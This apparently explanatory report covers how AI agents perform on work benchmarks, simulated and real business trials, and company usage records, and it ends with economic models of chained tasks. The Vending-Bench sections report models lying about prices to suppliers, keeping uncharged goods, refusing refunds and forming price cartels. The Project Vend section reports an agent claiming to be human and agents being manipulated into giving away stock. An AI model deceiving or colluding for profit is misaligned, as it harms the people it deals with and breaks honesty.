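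Nearly all of the gap between the two headlines of summer 2026, "less than five per cent" in June and one in four in July, came from differences between the tests. The June headline described Claude Opus 4.6 and the July headline described the newer GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Model dates matter far more if someone is still quoting either headline in December.

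### Context, colleagues and responsibility

Like METR's tasks, each project in the Remote Labor Index had to include all the information needed to complete it, and the researchers asked freelancers for anything missing. An agent doesn't need context built up on the job, such as which manager wants to see a draft first. That may partly explain why, in the same month, Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects while the models that Hong tested fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

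These tests also mostly leave out colleagues and clients. The original prompts for the Remote Labor Index told agents not to ask any questions, whereas a human designer could call the client. In *TheAgentCompany* and tau-bench, LLMs play the other people and answer at once, so agents don't have to deal with people who are away or who object to a decision a week later. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found that tests of agents concentrate on skills such as getting information and working with computers. It recommends more tests of interacting with others, and of management and legal work.

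A failed run in these tests has no consequences for anyone. In paid work, a freelancer who passed off a generated picture as a render of a real 3D model could lose the client, and a firm can ask an employee to explain a mistake and fix it. The tests can also count an ugly logo and a payment to the wrong supplier as one failure each, although a client can simply reject the logo and the payment could do more harm. *ShellBench* compares seven sets of professional tasks and finds that only AutomationBench has a component that tests safety.

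A client who hires an agent with a 41% automation rate still has to check its work to find the 41% that is good. In 2025, evaluators took only 11 minutes per project on average, but many of the agents' mistakes were obvious, and the evaluators could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a client would not normally have. Mazeika and colleagues expect checking to take longer as the agents' work improves.

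## Trials in which agents run a business or trade

Since early 2025, researchers have given agents whole businesses to run, some simulated and some real, and measured the results in money. In a business, the effects of a decision can take weeks to appear, a delay that most of the tests described so far lack. Someone who runs a shop, for example, orders stock before knowing what will sell, and may not discover for weeks that a price or a supplier was a mistake.

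### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the agent-testing company Andon Labs, gave an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. The agent searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email and sets prices. It also instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to fill the machine and collect the cash. Another model writes the suppliers' replies, and sales depend on price, variety, weather and the day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

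No single step of the task is hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried it, working for five hours, ended with $844. But Sonnet's worst run made no sales and ended with $476, and every other model also had at least one run that ended with less than the person did.

The collapses usually began when an agent told its helper to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email. The goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have fixed this, but the agents treated the error as a sign of something worse. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action at one second's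 notice. In another run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which has no effect, and could not call a tool for about 1,300 messages.

The original mistake would have cost almost nothing to repair. Running out of memory doesn't explain the failures well, since Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history exceeded the 30,000 tokens it could read. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents that could read more of their history did worse. The failures resemble the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, because the agent's false conclusions become part of the text it reads next. Backlund and Petersson did not test for this effect.

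Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lengthens the run to a full year. It adds suppliers who try to cheat, late deliveries, trusted suppliers who go out of business, and customers who demand refunds. Only the bank balance at the end counts. These are averages of five or six runs from autumn 2026, rounded to the nearest $100:

| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
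| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, so the early collapses no longer limit them. Their results differ largely because some are better at finding cheap suppliers and negotiating. With so few runs, small differences mean little. The gap between the top two models is about the same as the $1,074 margin that Andon Labs gives for Astra's average. Model fees for a year are $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol.

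Whether these agents beat people depends on how skilled the people are. The human who made $844 on the first version was a beginner with one attempt. For the second version, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, four times Astra's balance. That figure does not come from a person actually playing.

Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Remote Labor Index in November, came only twelfth here. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about how the simulation calculates sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also haggled weakly and placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have made it cautious, and if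 so, the score is a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

### Profit and honesty

Vending-Bench's instructions tell the agent that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance". Some models increase that balance by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests.

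In Vending-Bench Arena, several competing agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

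Andon Labs reported that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it made the most money, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty. But a balance of $9,000 could come from good purchasing, invented quotes or unpaid refunds, and readers can't tell which from the balance alone. The simulation also ends after a year, so an agent loses nothing if the suppliers it deceived would refuse to deal with it afterwards.

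### A simulated startup

A vending agent that sets a bad price sees lower sales the next day. He, Jain and colleagues (2026) designed *YC-Bench* to give slower feedback. The agent starts with $200,000 and eight employees, and has to keep a startup going for a year by accepting jobs from six clients. Finishing a job earns money and the client's trust, which can reduce the work needed for that client's later jobs by up to half. Each finished job also raises the salary of everyone who worked on it, so a firm that takes many small jobs ends up with a payroll it can't afford.

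With about a third of the clients, the amount of work at least triples once the agent accepts a job, and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward. The agent has to identify these clients from its past failures, but it sees only the last 20 turns and its own notes.

He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Only two other models made a profit on average, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. The three leaders recognised bad clients, wrote rules against dealing with them, and mostly followed the rules. In one run, which ended at $750,000, Opus still accepted a job from a client on its blacklist. Because each model had only three runs, one such run changes the average a lot.

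Writing down a sound strategy did not ensure that an agent followed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded a correct formula for whether a job was feasible, along with a rule to do one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four tasks without inspecting them. It averaged about seven tasks at once and went bankrupt in two of three runs. Oota and colleagues found the same gap between plans and actions in much shorter tasks. The setting probably contributed, because the researchers' standing instructions to every agent were to run several tasks at once when possible, even though an employee who works on two tasks does each at half speed.

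These models date from early 2026. In June, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested newer ones on running a simulated startup for 500 days. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than the $1 million they started with, but a simple rule-based program beat every model. *AutoVend* (2026) has agents run a network of vending machines where each restocking visit costs money, and four of five agents did worse than a fixed rule for managing stock. Such comparisons can favour the rules, since the people who write them may know how the simulation works, while an agent has to learn this during the run. Even so, a firm with a stable process and good records might do better having an agent help write the stock rule than letting the agent decide every order.

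### A shop in Anthropic's office

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Employees of Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

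The shop lost money, in large part because the agent gave in to its customers. They persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when almost every customer worked there. The agent agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but offered them again within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. For about a day, it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. Anthropic could not determine what triggered this or why it stopped.

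Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a more successful shop, which expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic gave the agent a web browser and a system for tracking customers and orders, and made sure it could always see what each item had cost. Payment links let it collect money before ordering. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both were more realistic. A person still had to approve every purchase from a supplier.

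Anthropic also added two agents. One designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks this agent helped partly because its job was clearly separate. The other acted as a chief executive meant to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It was a poor check on the shopkeeper's weaknesses because it ran on the same model and shared many of them.

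It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic also switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 during the same period, and it notes that its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. The agents also still needed people to step in. They were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance until an employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

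Less friendly customers did more damage in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where a shop agent and an executive agent started with $1,000. Futurism reports that they ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that reporters had systematically manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock. Even an agent that buys well and sets sensible prices can lose everything if customers can persuade it to abandon those prices.

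### Public shops and new companies

Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public. An agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a store in San Francisco. In August 2026, Luna made headlines over the dismissal of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Headlines saying that Luna fired the worker therefore overstate its authority. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote.

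The store was losing money in September, and *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that a café run by an agent called Mona was too. On most days the café makes fewer than ten sales, and on many days the fees for running the model equal or exceed the café's revenue. Many human-run cafés also lose money, and without a similar café under a human manager, nobody can say how much of the loss the agent caused.

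Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* at least compares models under the same rules. Three models each started five real online businesses of their own design, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the agents had bank accounts, card payments and web hosting, and that the rules allowed no human help and no unsolicited messages to potential customers. All 15 businesses lost money:

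| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra ranked first without selling anything, mostly because it spent little. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Fable 5.2, which had been overly cautious in the simulated year, made 11 of the 12 sales. Few human founders would show a profit after three days either, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model could build a company. The trial does show that agents can now set up a working business and take payments without help, though that is different from finding customers.

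### Agents trading with agents

If agents make bargaining easier, firms might buy more from outside and do less themselves, but that also depends on how good the bargains are. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, uses agents to represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks their agents what they offer, may negotiate, and then pays. Because the customers and businesses are artificial, researchers can calculate how much value the customers get and compare it with what an ideal agent would have achieved. They can also have a business try to manipulate the customers' agents.

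Among other weaknesses, the Microsoft researchers found a bias toward first offers. Suppose one supplier sells chairs at $150 and replies at once, while a second sells the same chairs at $130 and replies a minute later. A buyer's agent that takes the first acceptable offer pays $20 too much per chair. If many agents behave this way, suppliers gain more from replying quickly than from cutting prices.

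In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 of its employees (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and then an agent for each person posted offers and haggled on Slack. Nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

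Anthropic also ran three parallel markets without real exchanges. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This random assignment makes the comparison more reliable than most in this field. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

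The participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues who had little reason to cheat them. They did not notice the difference between the models, rating deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A firm whose purchasing agent is weaker than its suppliers' agents could therefore overpay on every order without anyone complaining.

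## Records of agents at work inside companies

Company records show which tasks employees hand to agents in their everyday work, how often they step in, and sometimes whether the work succeeds. In a trial like Anthropic's shop, by contrast, researchers pick the agent's job. But company records don't include a comparison with the same work done without agents, so they can't show how much difference the agents made. Most published records also come from companies that sell agents and choose what to release.

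### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The most detailed records cover OpenAI's research organisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) puts agent use in mid-August at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total running time was shorter than the time people worked.

OpenAI calculates this figure by adding up the hours that agents run and dividing by eight, so it means about 25 hours of running time per eight-hour human day. Fortune (2026) misread it as more than three days of "research output" for each day of human work. Running time doesn't measure output, since an agent that spends the night on a dead end adds more than a workday to the total, while one that finishes a day's work in 20 minutes adds almost nothing.

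OpenAI also classified the text its agents produced by the stage of research it served, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. All categories had grown by August, and technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share. Counting text probably understates planning somewhat, since a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the code for an experiment can take thousands of lines. But OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

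Some of the work now delegated to agents used to go to colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead.

Over the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

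### Success without help

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report estimated how often agents finish a task with no human intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

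Nobody timed a person doing these tasks. The September report explains the basic method, which OpenAI updated for November:

1. An AI classifier goes through the researchers' sessions with their agents.
2. It sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would take.
3. It looks for evidence of how each task turned out, and OpenAI leaves out the tasks whose outcome is uncertain.
4. OpenAI drops any point on its charts that rests on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

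The third step could bias the results, because the remaining tasks are probably easier to verify than the researchers' work as a whole. A crashed program or a passed test may leave clearer evidence than a mediocre analysis does. The time estimates are also probably rougher than METR's.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and success varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users. At these rates, if a team's tasks were one fifth monitoring and four fifths serving code, its agents would succeed on about 36% of them. If the team moved to an even split, the rate would rise to 52% with no improvement in the agents.

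OpenAI's 25% figure counts only tasks that agents completed without intervention. The other 75% include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is misleading in summarizing the result as a 75% failure rate on complex coding tasks of this kind.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per OpenAI researcher in October. The median researcher's daily use, valued at OpenAI's list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Emberson's outside analysis, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds the same pace. Running time grew much more slowly than the dollar value of use. Part of the difference is probably due to a switch to more expensive models, which OpenAI lists among the possible causes,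 so the dollar figures are a poor measure of growth in the agents' work.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. That suggests researchers find the agents very useful, but it is weak evidence of how much the agents speed up their work. METR (2026) had criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

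The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, agents are already starting to help with planning as well as carrying out the tasks people delegate to them.

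### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

Naam uses these records to argue against the best-known charts of AI progress. At 80% success, the horizon expected from METR's tests is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For most models, Naam takes the expected horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into one number. Naam matches each company's records with the models it was using.

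Naam also compares the companies' records with the 26.7-hour horizon expected for the best model on 1 September, and gets larger ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The published success rates allow a rough check. Taking the middle of each band as 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing METR's type of curve through the two points for each month gives the following:

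| Horizon inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figure for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, though it is an extrapolation to tasks far shorter than the two-hour tasks in the data. The gap at 50% is also large, as METR reportedly measured GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours, or a work week, in recent tests, which is 18 times the October figure.

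The table also complicates Naam's second claim, that agents improve much more slowly at real work than the charts predict. Over seven months, the horizon at 80% success barely moved, but the horizon at 50% grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is only moderately slower than the 3.6-month doubling on METR's tests, and with two points per month and a changing mix of tasks, the difference could easily be noise.

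Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the ECI may not be the right measure. Converting a general index into a time horizon adds error, but the comparison at 50% does not use the ECI and still shows a large gap.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead, in which case records from OpenAI and Google would be weak evidence about the best agents. This weakens the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare one company's records with the best model from any company. It matters much less for the ratio of 33, which uses matched models.

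The third objection, that some tasks are impossible, is more serious. A benchmark task normally has a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist or to make a bad idea work. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With a curve as shallow as October's, this alone cuts the 80% horizon to about a third. If 18% of tasks were impossible, the horizon would shrink by a factor of 32, enough to account for almost all of Naam's gap at OpenAI. Nobody outside the company knows what share of its tasks are impossible.

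Impossible tasks have much less effect on the horizon at 50% success. Even if 18% of tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon would only halve, so most of the eighteenfold gap at that level would remain. The 50% horizon is therefore better for comparing workplaces with benchmarks.

Other differences between the two kinds of measurement affect both levels:

- **Choice of tasks.** As agents improve, people give them harder work. An agent could then get much better while its success rate stayed flat. People also learn what agents are bad at and stop delegating it, which has the opposite effect.
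- **Help.** METR gives its agents complete instructions at the start. A researcher may type one vague sentence and add the details later. If the classifier counts those details as an intervention, the agent fails to qualify as unaided for a reason that METR's tests exclude.
- **Human times.** If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a researcher who knows the code would take, the same task gets a shorter time at OpenAI than at METR, whose professionals are new to each project.

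The second difference could be very large. If more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved help in October, their success rate with help was above 70%, twice the unaided rate, and the 50% horizon for a researcher and agent together was well beyond eight hours.

Naam is right that employees can't yet rely on agents to complete a week of work on their own. The ratio of 33 is much less certain, and these records are too short to establish that the gap is growing.

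### Faster research at Anthropic

Neither success rates on tasks nor the amount of code written measures how much faster research goes. In a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's rising code output, Thomas Kwa of METR considers a researcher who spends four hours a day coding and four deciding what to test, with every experiment needing both in the same proportion. Even if agents made the coding instantaneous, the researcher could only double the number of experiments. If the company's code output rises eightfold, much of the extra code must be going to less valuable experiments, or replacing some of the thinking researchers used to do before trying an idea.

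Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The figure is a share of work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate.

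Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR then examined Anthropic from the inside. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

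METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

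The same analysis with models from all developers gives only 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its growth since, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Outsiders can't fully check the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence was open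 to several interpretations.

One of the missing parts is especially relevant to how far delegation can go. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. METR has a good record of publishing its own errors, but readers can't check this conclusion without the redacted analysis.

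The redactions matter partly because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company commits to treating AI-driven progress as dramatic once overall capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

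METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) goes further, concluding from the public evidence that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The inference from the evidence to the threshold is open to question because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where agents do best, while the threshold concerns capabilities overall.

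Google reached a more modest conclusion about itself in the month METR's fieldwork ended. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, finds that agents are automating some components of AI research while people remain involved, but it finds no significant acceleration of the research from end to end. Google may be behind Anthropic, or it may be measuring something else. An agent can fully automate a component without speeding up the whole process if researchers then wait for computing time.

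### Agents in other companies

Employees of AI companies are unusual users because they have the newest models, often before anyone else, and colleagues who can fix the tools. In OpenAI's data on business customers, 9% of weekly users at typical firms use plugins, which connect an agent to a company's data and tools. The share is 21% at the firms that use AI most intensively and 95% at OpenAI.

Customers are also delegating longer work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex inside and outside OpenAI. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest among people other than the software developers Codex was first meant for. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a person more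 than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

By May, 80.6% of individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 70.2% had given it one that would take more than an hour, according to OpenAI. These figures include users who mostly gave it short tasks and users whose long tasks failed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how closely people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median stretch of work lasted around 45 seconds before the agent stopped. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and habits limited the agent as much as its own abilities did.

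Experienced users in that study gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This works for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but it is too late to step in once the furniture firm has paid its supplier.

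Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, distinguishes automation from augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth. In augmentation, the user and the model work on it together, for example by revising a draft several times. According to the September 2025 report, the share of conversations in which users gave an instruction and took the result had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 77% of use was automation. Part of that difference arises because some tasks sent by software, such as processing a thousand invoices, don't require discussion.

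Delegating a task in this sense can still mean asking for a single piece of text. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which comes closer to business processes, surveyed 306 people who work on agents and studied 20 cases in depth. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, about as many as the furniture firm's invoice requires. In 74%, developers relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

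The models have improved a great deal since that survey, so the typical limit may be higher now. But ability was only one reason for the limit. Many teams also deliberately kept their agents to short, predictable workflows, because reliability was their main difficulty and they had no good way to test longer ones.

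## Economic theory of delegating whole sequences of work

A better text generator shortens the steps of a clerk's work, but the clerk still has to stop and check each one. An agent that does several steps in a row removes the stops between them, which can save more time than speeding up any single step. But an early mistake then affects more steps before anyone sees it.

Standard economic models of automation leave out this trade-off. They treat work as a set of separate tasks, each assigned to a machine or a person depending on which is cheaper. Newer theories include the links between steps, but their conclusions depend heavily on assumptions about errors, checking and the supply of work.

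### Chains of steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) starts from a series of steps that a firm must complete in order. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person checks the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps, which the researchers call a chain, with a person checking only the last result. They count a step as automated only if it is part of a chain and nobody checks it directly.

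If a check fails, the AI starts the chain again. An attempt that succeeds with probability *Q* takes 1/*Q* tries on average, so for a chain whose steps succeed with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ,

expected checking time = *t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where *t* is the time one check takes. Adding a step lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, but it adds no extra check.

Suppose the furniture firm gives an agent five steps: reading the invoice, fetching the order, fetching the warehouse record, matching the three, and preparing the payment for approval. A clerk takes 5 minutes to check any one step, or 8 minutes to check only the final result.

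| Accuracy per step | Checking every step | Checking only the final result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 75% | 33 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 70% | 36 minutes | 48 minutes |

At 95% accuracy, the whole chain succeeds 77% of the time, so the clerk rarely has to check more than twice. At 70% it succeeds only 17% of the time and needs about six attempts. The two methods break even at just over 75%.

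This calculation assumes checks are perfect. If the final check misses three in ten wrong results, about 8% of the invoices that pass will be wrong, even at 95% accuracy. With five separate checks that each miss one error in ten, fewer than 3% of the invoices that pass would be wrong. The calculation also assumes that each attempt fails independently. If the agent makes the same mistake on every attempt, the clerk has to take over.

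It must also be possible to restart the chain, which is why the one in the example stops before payment. Finally, the example assumes that machine time is free, as it is for a firm with an unlimited subscription, but six attempts with an expensive model could cost more than the clerk's time.

Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. They show that this can lead a firm to give AI a step that a person does better, as in this example, with times in minutes:

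| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI's result | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI only the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Giving all three to AI takes 15.6 minutes, even though AI fails at the second step 70% of the time. The chain needs about four attempts, but each adds only the four-minute check at the end.

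The saving depends on that four-minute check revealing any error in the first step, whose output takes 25 minutes to check separately. This is plausible for some software, where a final test can expose a fault introduced much earlier, but less so for a report, which can read well even if a figure in the underlying data is wrong.

The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. In another of the researchers' examples, AI is fairly good at two steps and poor at two others. If the steps it does well alternate with the steps it does poorly, the fastest method is to do all four by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two steps it does well are next to each other, one check covers both and the total falls to about 24 minutes. A measure that counts only how many steps AI can do would give the two workflows the same score.

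Better AI may therefore bring small gains for a while and then a large one. In the invoice example, raising accuracy from 75% to 95% saves 7 minutes per invoice if the firm keeps checking every step, but 23 minutes if it switches to checking only the final result. Demirer and colleagues relate this pattern to the history of electricity and computers, whose full benefits came only after firms reorganised production around them.

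Their evidence for chains is suggestive. In a US database of occupations, tasks people already do with AI are next to each other more often than expected by chance, in runs that average 1.45 tasks. A task is also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before or after it does, once the researchers account for differences between kinds of work. But a language model supplied the order of the tasks, and the data on AI use come from conversations with Claude. Also, two neighbouring tasks can both involve AI without an agent having done them in a single sequence.

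For business processes, Demirer and colleagues used sequences that practitioners had written down. Firms appeared to use AI for fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were more scattered. The same test on occupations showed no clear effect. The researchers describe all these results as associations, not as proof that chaining caused the pattern.

### The steps left to people

In Thomas Kwa's example, a researcher who spends half the day coding could only double the number of experiments even if coding took no time. More generally, removing a share *s* of the time a process takes speeds it up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), or 10 when *s* is 90%. This assumes that every unit of output still needs the remaining steps and that those steps take as long as before.

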